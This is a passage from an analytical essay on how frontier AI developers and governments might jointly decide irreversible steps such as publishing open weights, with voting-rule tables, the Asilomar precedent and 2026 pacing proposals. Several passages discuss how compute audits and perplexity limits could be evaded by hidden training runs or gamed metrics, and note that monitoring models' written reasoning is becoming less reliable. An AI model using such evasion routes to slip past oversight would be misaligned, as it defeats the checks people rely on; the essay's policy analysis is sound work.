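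Much depends on how officials use that chance. The ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable, and preventing misuse is only one of its aims. It could refuse a licence to keep a valuable technology from rivals, or grant one for a dangerous model because open weights win Chinese companies foreign customers. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) notes that, until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance. Moonshot still published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, so the proposal has not ended the release of powerful open models.

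American export law has a similar gap. The Harvard Law Review essay describes an exception for widely disseminated software. Open-weight models have also escaped export licensing because nobody can contain them after publication, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. Developers in both countries could therefore avoid some controls by publishing more, which would make the remaining risk harder to reverse.

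### Do developers move to escape regulation?

Developers often warn that they might leave a place with strict rules. In 2024 OpenAI told Senator Scott Wiener that his bill, SB 1047, could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Wiener replied that the bill would apply to any company doing business in the state, so a company could not avoid it by moving its head office. The governor vetoed the bill, so OpenAI's warning was never tested. OpenAI and Anthropic stayed in San Francisco after a weaker law took effect in 2026, but that law gave them little reason to leave.

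Companies have moved for other reasons. Manus, a start-up that builds AI agents using other companies' models, moved its headquarters from China to Singapore in 2025, when American restrictions on investment in Chinese AI were causing difficulties for its backers. A start-up that rents its models can move much more easily than a company that needs its own large data centres. Even so, leaving may not free a company from its home government. When Meta agreed to buy Manus, the Chinese government announced a review of whether the deal complied with its export rules.

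There is much better evidence that developers change their releases. Meta withheld models from Europe, and OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there. It restored the service about four weeks later with clearer privacy information and an age check.

In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) studied the hourly output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries around the time of Italy's ChatGPT ban. Italian output fell by about half in the first two working days of the ban and then recovered, while the use of tools for evading online blocks rose. A national ban on a hosted model may therefore have little lasting effect on determined users if the model remains available elsewhere.

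### Are permissive governments making a mistake?

A government may allow a risky step because it underestimates the danger, as in the example of the ten governments. Or it may understand the danger but care more about growth, military strength or its citizens' freedom to use new technology. The American executive order says the country refuses to stifle innovation with burdensome regulation and names global dominance in AI as a goal. Better safety tests might not change the decisions of a government with those priorities.

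A government may also count only the harm to its own people. Suppose a release is worth 5 units to the country that permits it and does 50 units of harm, spread evenly across the world's population. The United States has about 4 per cent of that population, so it would suffer 2 units of harm and gain 3 overall. China, with about 17 per cent, would suffer 8.5 and lose 3.5 overall. A country with 1 per cent would gain 4.5, although the world would lose 45. Small countries therefore have the most to gain by using loose rules to attract developers. This reasoning is less tempting if the danger is human extinction, because a country's benefits are worthless if all its people die.

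Loose rules may be right for the country that adopts them. Gordon reports that Chinese open models are popular in many developing countries, which see them as a good compromise between price and performance. A country with few doctors and teachers may gain more from cheap AI than a rich country does, so it could reasonably accept a higher risk. Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia argue that open models also strengthen competition and cyberdefence, according to 高. Evidence about attacks and repairs could partly test this claim, in which all three companies have a commercial interest.

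The American government's change of course suggests that it had been lenient partly because it thought the danger was lower. On the day he returned to office in January 2025, Trump revoked an order that had required AI companies to test their models and share the results. In June 2026, after models had become much better at hacking, his administration asked for early access to them and restricted two of Anthropic's. Its stated goals had hardly changed, so it probably acted because its estimate of the danger had risen. Its decision to leave open weights out of the framework is harder to interpret, because it could reflect a low estimate of the risk, support for American open models or doubt that any rule could work.

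## When should a developer defer to others who would hold back?

A developer can decline to act on its own judgment even when no government stops it. Bostrom and colleagues recommend this in their "principle of conformity". Under this principle, anyone acting for the common good in a unilateralist situation should become less likely to go ahead alone, by just enough that, if everyone did the same, the curse would no longer cause the group to take too many steps. Where any member can veto a step, each should likewise become less willing to block it alone.

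The principle sets a goal but no method for reaching it. Actors could use pivotal-actor reasoning, or they could share their evidence and vote. Bostrom and colleagues also suggest moral deference, which they summarize as "comply in action, defy in thought". A developer can still believe, and argue publicly, that publishing its weights would do good, but it keeps them private because the other developers would keep them private.

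Keeping one's own opinion also helps the group, because independent opinions are better evidence than copied ones. A commenter on the LessWrong essay *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* therefore advises people to form their own opinions but coordinate with others before acting.

### Rules that need no meeting

Actors can follow some deference norms without talking to one another. The table shows how often five actors with independent errors would take a harmful step (V* = −1) and a good one (V* = +1) under each rule.

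| Rule that all five follow | Harmful step taken | Good step taken |
|---|---|---|
| Each acts on its own estimate | 58% | 99.99% |
| One arbitrary member decides | 16% | 84% |
| Each correctly predicts what a majority would want | 3% | 97% |
| The same, but optimists misread an opposed majority one time in five | 16% | 98% |

Bostrom and colleagues illustrate the second rule with height. The tallest person able to take the step decides, and everyone else holds back. Tall people are no more optimistic than others, so the group errs only as often as one person would. The rule requires everyone to know who else can act and which of them is tallest. It ignores what the others know and offers no protection if the tallest person is biased, and people are very unlikely to accept it. AI companies would also have to choose a deciding feature unrelated to optimism. The company with the most chips,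 for example, might have bought them because it was optimistic.

Another rule is to follow existing laws and customs, if the curse would disappear when everyone followed them. The decision then depends on an established procedure instead of on whoever is most eager to act. Bostrom and colleagues give an example from biology. After two studies in 2001 and 2002 that some people thought could help makers of biological weapons, a group of scientific journals agreed to screen papers for dangerous information and to seek outside advice. The agreement had no legal force, but an editor who followed it no longer decided alone. Such rules are relatively easy to accept because people already support them. They fail where the institution is biased or where countries have different laws. Developers who release open weights have little to defer to, since even the White House's voluntary framework leaves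 open weights out.

The last rule is to take a step if and only if a majority of those able to take it would vote for it. Predicting that vote accurately removes the bias, because the middle opinion then decides rather than one extreme estimate. Read literally, the rule also obliges a developer to take a step it opposes if most of the others would approve, although someone more willing would usually go first.

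However, the curse can recur when developers have to predict what the majority thinks, because a harmful step still goes ahead if a single optimist wrongly believes that the majority agrees. In the table, when members misread the majority one time in five, the rule is no better at stopping harmful steps than letting one arbitrary member decide.

The rule does not help an actor that knows only its own estimate. If good and harmful steps are equally common, a favourable estimate is evidence that the step is good, and therefore that most others favour it too, so the actor would go ahead just as a naive one would. Bostrom and colleagues accept that people tend to overestimate how many others agree with them, but still expect the rule to help somewhat, as long as the keenest actors realise that they are unusually optimistic. A developer needs separate evidence of what its rivals think to realise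 this.

### Would most developers publish these weights?

Suppose a developer wants to apply the majority rule before publishing the weights of a model that is good at hacking. It cannot simply count how many rivals publish theirs, because rivals may publish or withhold weights for commercial reasons. Commey explains that secrecy protects a company's hold on its users whether or not it makes anyone safer, and that openness can undercut a competitor's product while other people suffer the harm from misuse. Rivals' choices therefore do not necessarily show whether they think such weights should be published.

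Stated criteria are somewhat better evidence. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes a high-level consensus on judging openness by the marginal risk a release adds. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) calls it irresponsible to release the weights of models capable of creating weapons of mass destruction. Its example is a model with expert knowledge of viruses, which could help unskilled people engineer a catastrophic weapon. Neither document is a poll of developers, but a developer could still reasonably predict that most of its peers would reject the first open model of that kind and accept one that added almost nothing to what people could already download.

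Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro lies between these cases. If only companies with a model as good at hacking as Anthropic's Mythos 5 had a vote, the voters in November 2026 would probably have been Moonshot and the leading American companies, which kept their best models closed. But on Moonshot's own test, an open model from DeepSeek did slightly better than Kimi K3.1 Pro. DeepSeek would probably have voted for publication, and the others would have had less reason to object because its model was open.

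When the predicted vote is close, the developer should wait, because publication is irreversible. It also needs a way to stop waiting once the reasons for waiting no longer hold. Commey suggests that a developer state in advance what would reopen its decision, such as new foreign model weights, a large fall in the cost of running a model or a failure to deliver promised defences.

### Whose views should count?

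The people able to take a step are often the easiest to identify, but they may not be the right group to vote on it, since pessimists may have stayed out of the field. Bostrom and colleagues consider also giving a vote to everyone competent to judge the step, or everyone it would affect. Suppose three people can act and two of them are in favour, but almost all of the millions who would be affected are against. The two-to-one vote seems a poor reason to go ahead.

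Outsiders may lack the facts they need to judge whether something should be released. In an example from Bostrom and colleagues' working paper, a few scientists know how to make HIV spread through the air and wonder whether to publish. They cannot ask the public without revealing the secret, but they could imagine that the public already knew it and consider whether those people would want it released to a world that didn't. AI developers can consult others more easily, because they can let outside experts test a model without publishing its weights.

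Specialists are better at estimating how dangerous a release is, while the people it affects have a claim to decide how much danger they will accept. A developer could therefore rely on specialists to estimate the risk and on the wider public to set the acceptable limit. When it imagines how others would vote on a release, it should decide whose votes count before guessing the result, since it could otherwise get almost any result it wanted by choosing the voters afterwards.

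Bostrom and colleagues also consider a member who wants to vote but won't obey the result. In their example, five countries can each alter the climate, and four agree to follow a majority vote while the fifth will go ahead whatever the outcome. They suggest that letting the fifth country vote would be unfair to the other four, who have given up some of their freedom to decide, and that excluding it might encourage countries to accept the result.

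Excluding the fifth country from the vote does not make the step less likely. At V* = −1, five countries that all obey the majority take the step 3 per cent of the time. If the fifth does as it likes, this rises to 17 per cent, whether or not it votes (counting a tie as a refusal). The fifth country acts anyway when it favours the step, and when it opposes the step, three of the other four must approve whether or not it votes. Exclusion therefore helps only if it persuades the fifth country to accept the result.

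### Does history favour people who act alone?

Bostrom and colleagues concede that following the principle might not have made history go better, because much progress came from mavericks whose contemporaries opposed them. In their working paper, they admit that the principle seems to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Church and stopped promoting the view that the earth goes round the sun. They add that his case may not fit the model, since few others may have been able to do what he did and not everyone involved cared only about the common good.

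Bostrom and colleagues also discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret American study of the Vietnam War. Most people with access to the study presumably thought that leaking it would do no good, so if Ellsberg had imagined a vote among them, he would have kept silent. Bostrom and colleagues reply that a wider electorate might have supported him, which is plausible because the war affected millions of people outside the government. A commenter on the LessWrong essay also defends him, arguing that many of the insiders were involved in the conduct the papers exposed and so were not impartial judges of the common good.

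*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that in most areas the benefits of acting alone far exceed the costs, and cites Stanislav Petrov, Oskar Schindler, Ignaz Semmelweis and Harriet Tubman as examples. It also argues that people already understand the dangers in fields such as weapons technology, where altruists acting alone are at most a minor factor. Anyone who wants to stop a developer from acting alone should therefore give specific reasons to expect harm rather than appeal to a general rule of deference.

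These examples support dissent better than they support risky steps on everyone's behalf. Schindler and Tubman rescued people from governments and slaveholders who were not seeking the good of all. Semmelweis made doctors wash their hands, a practice a hospital could try and then abandon. Petrov, a Soviet officer, judged in 1983 that a warning of American missiles was false and did not report an attack, so he is remembered for holding back. The demand for specific reasons is fair, but it does not remove the curse, because the developer that goes ahead will be the one least convinced by those reasons.

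Armstrong accepts the argument for the curse and asks where it matters in practice. Existing institutions already manage many such problems, as when governments negotiate over pollution. He mentions a view associated with the statesman Edmund Burke, that traditions contain collective wisdom and restrain dangerous tendencies, but he thinks people who don't share it can still see that institutions adapt to past problems. Overconfidence is even useful in markets. An entrepreneur should take the curse as a warning that they will probably fail, but society gains when many people try.

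Armstrong expects such checks to be missing for future AI. He says a large technology company with a doubtful product should take extra care and not rely on its own first judgment, though he does not say it must abandon the product. He thinks smaller companies need to worry less, because regulators can more easily withdraw their products. That is little reassurance about open weights, which no regulator can withdraw, even if the publisher is small.

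### How good are the replies?

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people may remember unilateral successes better than failures, perhaps because the successes were rarer but more spectacular. This possibility weakens the objection but doesn't refute it, because some failures, such as leaded petrol and the introduction of rabbits to Australia, are also well known, and nobody has counted a representative sample of successes and failures. If a few spectacular successes outweighed many failures, acting alone would still have been worthwhile overall.

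Their working paper adds that humanity may have been lucky. Thousands of gambles on science might all have depended on whether new knowledge tends to help, so centuries of success would count as only one winning bet. That would make history weaker evidence for acting alone than it appears, without making it stronger evidence for deferring.

A more useful reply is that other pressures used to discourage dissent so strongly that the curse partly offset them. If those pressures have faded, deference is now more valuable. The LessWrong essay denies that they have faded, citing punishment, tribal loyalty and the psychologist Solomon Asch's experiments on conformity. *Is Instinctive Conformism an Actually Rational?*, a blog post, suggests that people may already conform by instinct to about the right degree, so adding a conscious principle of deference would make them defer too much.

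Deferring too much could make developers miss many beneficial steps. In the earlier example with four actors, the best action threshold is 1, and with that threshold they miss 6 per cent of steps worth +1. If social pressure had already produced that threshold and a new norm raised it to 2, they would miss half of those steps. Bostrom and colleagues compare such a change to replacing one old shoe with a new boot, which makes walking harder.

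Deferring to others who would hold back is easier to justify for AI releases than for warnings about them. Customers and investors reward companies for releasing early, so they already have a reason not to hold back. Employees who criticise their company still risk their careers, so a norm against speaking out could easily suppress too many warnings.

The strongest reply is that some catastrophes are irreversible. One commenter on the essay argues that acting alone may be good "until it suddenly isn't", because new technology can determine humanity's future. Others object that people in every age could have said the same, citing gunpowder and the industrial revolution. But no one would have survived to record an invention that killed everyone, and a thousand steps worth +1 each would not make up for one worth −10,000. This justifies deferring to others only when a step could plausibly be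 that bad, and most AI releases could not.

Deference can also strengthen groups that are already powerful. The working paper gives the example of a cartel of mafia bosses who each believe they serve the common good. The cartel lasts longer if every boss defers to the rest. Similarly, leading AI companies that deferred only to one another might keep models closed because secrecy is profitable. This is a further reason to count outsiders' views.

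### What if only the careful defer?

The figures for each rule assume that everyone follows it. In the earlier example of five developers, four test well (a typical error of 0.5) and one tests poorly (a typical error of 2).

| Who defers | Harmful step (V* = −1) taken | Good step (V* = +1) taken |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 37% | Almost 100% |
| The four careful developers never act | 31% | 69% |
| The four careful developers correctly predict and follow the majority | 31% | 99.9% |
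| All five correctly predict and follow the majority | 0.1% | 99.9% |

A careful developer should not treat "never go first" as a safe rule. If the four careful developers never act, the decision passes to the developer least able to make it. Their restraint prevents few harmful steps and loses almost a third of the good ones. Following the majority avoids that loss but leaves most of the danger in place.

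Even if every developer agreed to defer, the rule would be hard to follow, because it makes a difference only when a developer has to forgo a step it believes is good. The earlier example of five equally accurate actors gives that developer a reason to defer, since an actor who disagrees with all the others is right less than 1 per cent of the time. But the developer may believe that it is better informed than the others, and deferring may also mean giving up income.

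Anthropic responds to this problem by making some of its commitments depend on its competitors' capabilities and safeguards. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no rival will soon have one, it promises to delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that all relevant rivals can make such an argument, it promises to match or exceed their precautions, and to delay until it can. Neither promise applies when a close rival has weak safeguards, although Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

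One developer's caution would reduce the risk more if it led others to hold back too. With five equally accurate naive developers, one that holds back lowers the chance of the harmful step from 58 to 50 per cent. If two others follow its example, the chance falls to 29 per cent. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) claims that such influence is real. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic, and reports that those companies almost always become more interested in that practice.

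Mowshowitz (2026) objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic also pushes its rivals to go faster by staying at the front, and that it could set an example from second place. Amodei agrees that this would work to some extent, but thinks a leader has more influence.

The kind of restraint matters too. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic in September to giving outside evaluators access similar to employees', whatever its rivals did, but argued that common limits on the speed of development required coordination. A company gives up much less of its lead by admitting evaluators than by stopping work, so rivals can more easily do the same. Anthropic has since gone somewhat further. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company has put off the first stage of training its next model until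 at least January over safety and security concerns. The delay will test whether rivals respond to a leading developer's restraint by slowing down or merely use the time to catch up.

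## Can frontier developers make irreversible decisions together?

A developer that defers to its rivals has to guess what they think. It could instead ask them through a joint decision procedure, an agreed way for several developers or governments to decide together whether a step may go ahead. In the basic model, a good procedure would prevent nearly all the mistakes that the unilateralist's curse causes. By early December 2026, the leading companies had shared some test results and proposed several ways of slowing down together, but each still decided for itself what to train and release.

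### How many votes should a step need?

The table compares rules for five actors whose errors are independent and follow a standard normal distribution. Each actor votes for the step if its own estimate is positive.

| Rule | Harmful step (V* = −1) taken | Good step (V* = +1) taken |
|---|---|---|
| One vote is enough (anyone may act) | 58% | 99.99% |
| Two votes | 18% | 99.7% |
| Three votes (majority) | 3% | 97% |
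| Four votes | 0.3% | 82% |
| All five votes (unanimity) | 0.01% | 42% |
| The five average their estimates and act if the result is positive | 1.3% | 98.7% |

Even requiring an optimist to find one supporter cuts the risk from 58 to 18 per cent and blocks almost no good steps. Bostrom and colleagues compared six strategies by expected payoff and found that a majority vote did almost as well as actors who knew the true value would. Another strategy was to pool all information and act on the best joint estimate, which in this example is the average of the individual estimates.

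Averaging works better than voting because voting discards the size of each estimate. Suppose three developers value a step at +0.1, +0.2 and +0.3, while two that have found a serious flaw value it at −2.6 and −3. A majority approves the step, although the average is −1. But averaging is easier to manipulate. If the developer at +0.2 reported +6 instead, the average would become positive, whereas exaggerating would not give that developer more weight in a vote. Both methods are less reliable when developers share errors. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, a majority wrongly approves the step 11 per cent of the time and the average does so 10 per cent.

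If a decision must be unanimous, a single pessimist can veto a good step. A step worth +1 passes 42 per cent of the time with five voters and only 18 per cent with ten. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate this with a Norse myth in which the god Baldr may leave the underworld if everything in the world weeps for him. One giantess does not weep, so he has to stay. If good and harmful steps are equally common, unanimity gains an average of 0.21 per step, no more than letting any developer act alone, while a majority vote gains 0.47.

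The effect of requiring unanimous consent depends on what happens if the vote fails. If a release needs everyone's consent, the most pessimistic member can block it. But if everyone must agree to a pause, the most optimistic member decides, just as they would without an agreement, and the harmful step would still go ahead 58 per cent of the time. A voluntary pause that binds only those who accept it works the same way.

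Irreversible harm can justify requiring more than a majority. Requiring four votes instead of three blocks the steps that get exactly three, which are 15 per cent of good steps and 2.8 per cent of harmful ones. If good and harmful steps are equally common, the stricter rule is therefore better when the harm from a harmful step is more than about five times the gain from a good one. By the same reasoning, unanimity is better than four votes only if the harm is more than about 150 times the gain.

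### The moratorium that led to Asilomar

Biologists once made a decision of this kind together. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put DNA from a virus that caused tumours in laboratory animals into a common gut bacterium. Colleagues feared that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer, and he postponed the experiment. Within two years, joining DNA from different organisms had become easy enough for many laboratories to do, so one scientist's caution was no longer enough to prevent the risk.

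In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, and the other would insert DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause tumours. According to Bostrom and colleagues, the moratorium held until February 1975, when scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and broadly agreed on guidelines for resuming research.

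The guidelines matched precautions to the estimated danger. Riskier experiments required more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the lab, and the most dangerous experiments had to wait. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, now opposed the restrictions, so requiring unanimity would have prevented an agreement. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued detailed rules and made them a condition of its grants.

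AI lacks several of the conditions that made this possible:

- Most of the biologists depended on public grants, which the NIH could withhold. Frontier developers depend on investors and customers, who want new models.
- A delay of seven months cost a university laboratory little, while an AI company could lose much of its market.
- Biologists gained credit by publishing, so a secret experiment was of limited use to them. A company can profit from a model whose training it never describes.
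- The scientists at Asilomar had precautions that allowed them to resume work. The closest equivalent for AI may be monitoring a model's written reasoning, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reports that his company can rely on this less and less (Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*).

Berg wrote in 2008 that scientists at public institutions should work out rules with the public early, because it would be too late once company scientists dominated a field. But AI has one advantage, because only a few companies would have to agree, whereas many laboratories had to in 1974.

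Asilomar shows that scientists can pause work and later resume it, but it is weaker evidence that pausing prevents disasters. The feared epidemics did not occur even after the NIH relaxed its rules, so the original danger may have been small.

### What do developers share before deciding?

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Claude models declined to answer up to 70 per cent of the questions in some tests of factual accuracy, while its own reasoning models answered more often but made more mistakes. The companies had designed different tests, so the exchange could reveal flaws that one set would miss. But all the models were already public, so the results came too late to affect their release.

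The Frontier Model Forum is a more permanent channel. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined a year later. In 2025 its members agreed to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying abilities. The Forum also describes common test methods. For example, to test whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon, a developer can ask novices to carry out a harmless simulation of the main steps, some with the model's help and some without, and compare how often each group succeeds. But each developer draws its own conclusions from the results, under its own safety policy.

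Government institutes can test models before release, as the British and American institutes did jointly in 2024 with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The institutes can warn the developer and their own governments, but they cannot stop a release themselves. A plan that OpenAI published in June 2026 would make such tests compulsory in the United States, but the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points out that the government's testers still could not block a model, and that the developer could release it if the testers missed a deadline.

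All these arrangements can help an optimistic developer correct its estimate, but the developer still makes the decision. An outside tester may also be unable to share what it learns. The evaluation group METR studied how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential information from the published report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it might help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that the removals had affected the evidence for them, but rival developers could not see the removed evidence and so could not pool it.

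### What do the proposals of 2026 commit anyone to?

In June 2026 Anthropic published research arguing that the world had no tools for deliberately slowing AI research that AI systems increasingly carried out themselves (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). Its chief executive also called for the government to have the power to block dangerous models (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). In its own plan that month, OpenAI wrote that no single laboratory or company should decide the pace of AI and that the choice belonged to democratic processes, though neither company promised to slow down in these statements.

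"Pacing the Frontier", the employees' letter of 28 July, went further in getting rivals to make the same request. Its signatories, 1,224 at first and more than 1,300 a week later, asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development across all frontier companies. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. According to a count reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, they made up 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's staff, 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google DeepMind's. Mowshowitz found SpaceXAI conspicuously absent. Nate Soares, who wants a worldwide ban, complained that the wording was too soft about the danger. The mild wording probably won more signatures, but it also means that readers can infer little from a signature about when the signatory would accept a slowdown.

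Pachocki's essay of 6 September came closer to a design for joint decisions. He wanted to turn companies' separate safety policies into widely mandated "safety bars", conditions that a developer must meet before it continues. Independent auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce them. Until such bars existed, he hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common. Three days later, OpenAI's head of global affairs set out the company's policy in more detail in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). OpenAI promised to support compulsory national rules, to develop industry standards even without the government, and to slow or stop work that posed an unacceptable risk, though it would still judge for itself which risks were unacceptable.

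Amodei published a three-step plan a few days later. First, Anthropic promised to admit outside evaluators. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. He thinks a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, because researchers couldn't learn much about controlling dangerous models from the weak ones they had then. Now, he argues, even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. In November, Amodei proposed legislation that would include speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development, but he rejected a complete halt as neither feasible nor desirable.

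The companies' most formal joint promise is an accord on controls, audits and board oversight that six of them signed at the White House on 29 September (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord has no legal force (Kanchwala, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*), but Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the government was considering making it binding.

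In November Pachocki proposed a first measurable limit, based on loss and other measurements, that developers would together commit not to cross until they had reached a specific goal in understanding and monitoring AI. Loss measures how badly a language model predicts text, which it learns to do early in its training. Lower loss usually means a more capable model. Perplexity is the same measure on a different scale. Pachocki also published OpenAI's figures, although they showed competitors where the company stood (Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

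Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), publishing his company's figures and offering to work on shared measures. But he thought loss had three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. One was that it does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems.

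| Proposal | What it binds anyone to do |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's research and OpenAI's plan (June) | Nothing |
| "Pacing the Frontier" (July) | Nothing |
| *An Alien Mind* (September) | OpenAI says it will withhold further scaling "as needed", which it decides itself |
| OpenAI's policy commitments (September) | OpenAI is to slow or stop if it judges a risk unacceptable |
| Amodei's three steps (September) | Anthropic is to admit outside evaluators |
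| White House accord (September) | Six companies are to accept controls and audits, without legal force |
| Pachocki's common limits (November) | Nothing until developers adopt them |
| Kaplan's reply (December) | No joint limit, but Anthropic has shared its figures |

None of these gives one developer a vote on another's decisions. But some companies have said what would persuade them to stop. Lawfare quotes a leading developer that expects to slow down or pause if others near the frontier verifiably do the same. Five such statements would not produce a pause if each company waited for the others to begin. The companies would need a common starting date and a way to check compliance. If the pause began once, say, four of the five had signed, no single company could block it.

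### Designing a procedure

A joint vote takes time, so it makes most sense for steps that nobody can reverse, such as publishing the weights of a model with dangerous new abilities. Developers could also vote on whether to let AI systems develop their successors without human control. Lehane, Amodei and Kaplan all oppose this under present conditions, which makes it a promising place to start. An agreement on open weights would be harder to reach, because OpenAI does not want frontier safety rules to become a policy against open models. Developers could usually release a hosted model without a vote.

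The companies able to take a step may be unusually optimistic about it. In the earlier example of this selection effect, a majority of five developers wrongly approved a step with V* = −1 about 31 per cent of the time. Adding four outside experts with independent, unbiased errors and requiring five votes out of nine would lower this to 8 per cent, as would keeping the five developers and requiring four votes. But the larger panel would approve a step with V* = +1 more than 99 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent for the five developers under the four-vote rule.

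Every voter should receive the full test results and write down an estimate before hearing the others', so that early speakers don't sway the rest. The group should vote again on a rejected proposal only if there is new evidence, because each repeat gives a harmful step another chance to pass. If five voters decided by majority on a step whose true value was V* = −1, and voted four times with fresh errors each time, the chance of it passing at least once would be 12 per cent, compared with 3 per cent for a single vote.

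Any common limit needs a measure that works for every company. Davidmanheim (2026) points out a problem with comparing loss in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*. Models process text in short pieces called tokens, and Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models predict the same 100-word passage equally well, each with a total loss of 150. If one divides the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 150, their losses per token are 1.5 and 1.0, and the second looks much more capable. Dividing total loss by the number of words instead would solve this particular problem.

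Pachocki's proposal to limit pre-training perplexity would not stop a company from manipulating the result. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, observe that a model could be extremely capable without ever using the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text badly and so appear to be within the limit. They still think the proposal would do some good, but less than other ways of slowing down.

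Auditors could verify compliance by checking how companies use their chips. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September, lists three quantities that outsiders could track: how computing power is divided, the share of AI research that AI itself performs, and how well people oversee it. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies log all their computing work and pay for independent checks of the log. In their illustration, a company takes most of the computing power it had used to make models more capable and moves it to serving customers and safety research. They estimate that a cap of 15 per cent on research into new capabilities, starting in January 2027, would delay an explosive acceleration of AI by about a year.

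The two researchers admit in the fuller version of their proposal that the basic version of this audit would not stop a determined cheat. They think auditors could limit the error to about 6 per cent with further measures. Hidden training runs are a separate problem, and shorter ones are harder to detect. If a monthly inspection has a one-in-five chance of detecting a hidden run, a six-month run escapes detection 26 per cent of the time and a three-month run 51 per cent.

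Small training runs may be the hardest to control. After Kaplan revealed that most of Anthropic's 2026 models had taken fewer than 10^26 calculations to train, backslashN worried in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) that people might soon be able to train dangerous models on unmonitored computers. Another commenter replied that Anthropic's most capable models might have used more. If training dangerous models comes to require little computing power, inspectors will have to watch many more sites.

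An agreement among five developers does not bind a sixth. If the five follow a majority vote and one naive outsider can also take the step, the chance that someone takes it at V* = −1 is 18 per cent. The chance rises to 31 per cent with two outsiders and 59 per cent with five, which is the same as for the original five alone with no agreement. The members would therefore need to admit new developers as they approached the frontier. Until those developers catch up, the agreement can still gain time for defenders. If an outsider then acts, the members should vote again instead of treating its decision as permission.

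### Four objections

The first objection is that a joint pause may be illegal. American competition law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement among rivals not to release better products may do so. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's argument that competitive bidding would lead to unsafe work, so companies can't assume that a concern for safety will protect them. According to Lawfare, even uncertainty about the law discourages cooperation on safety, and the problem is most serious for a coordinated pause.

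Governments can remove this obstacle. Congress could exempt specific safety agreements, or set the limits itself so that companies need no agreement. The Department of Justice can also tell companies in advance whether it intends to challenge a plan. Rivals take much less legal risk by sharing evidence of a dangerous flaw than by discussing launch dates. Pachocki's plan might also reduce the risk, because each company would adopt the limits separately. However, a court could still treat a coordinated set of promises as an agreement.

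A second worry is that the leading companies would write the rules to suit themselves. A pause that kept every company in its current position, for example, would protect the leader. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks why the industry should regulate itself, and notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei proposed slowing it down.

A limit on capability is harder to use to block competitors, because the leader reaches it first and must wait while others catch up, but it would have to apply equally to newcomers. Outside voters would also help, as would auditors whom the companies cannot choose. Anthropic has proposed assigning evaluators to developers so that companies cannot pick the most lenient one (The Decoder). The same method could select the outside experts on a voting panel.

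Distrust between the United States and China is harder to overcome. Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI and should not make it easier for China's ruling party to catch up. Each government may suspect that the other would use a pause to overtake it, and neither wants foreign inspectors to learn how its best models work.

The American and Chinese governments do not have to trust each other about everything to cooperate. They could begin by agreeing on a few acts that both consider dangerous and can observe, as the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union did when they banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere in 1963. Amodei reports that the White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline would not limit what either country may build, but it could help both recognise a common danger. American companies could also pause without China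 for less time than their lead. If the lead were seven months, a four-month pause would leave three, provided that the Chinese companies did not speed up.

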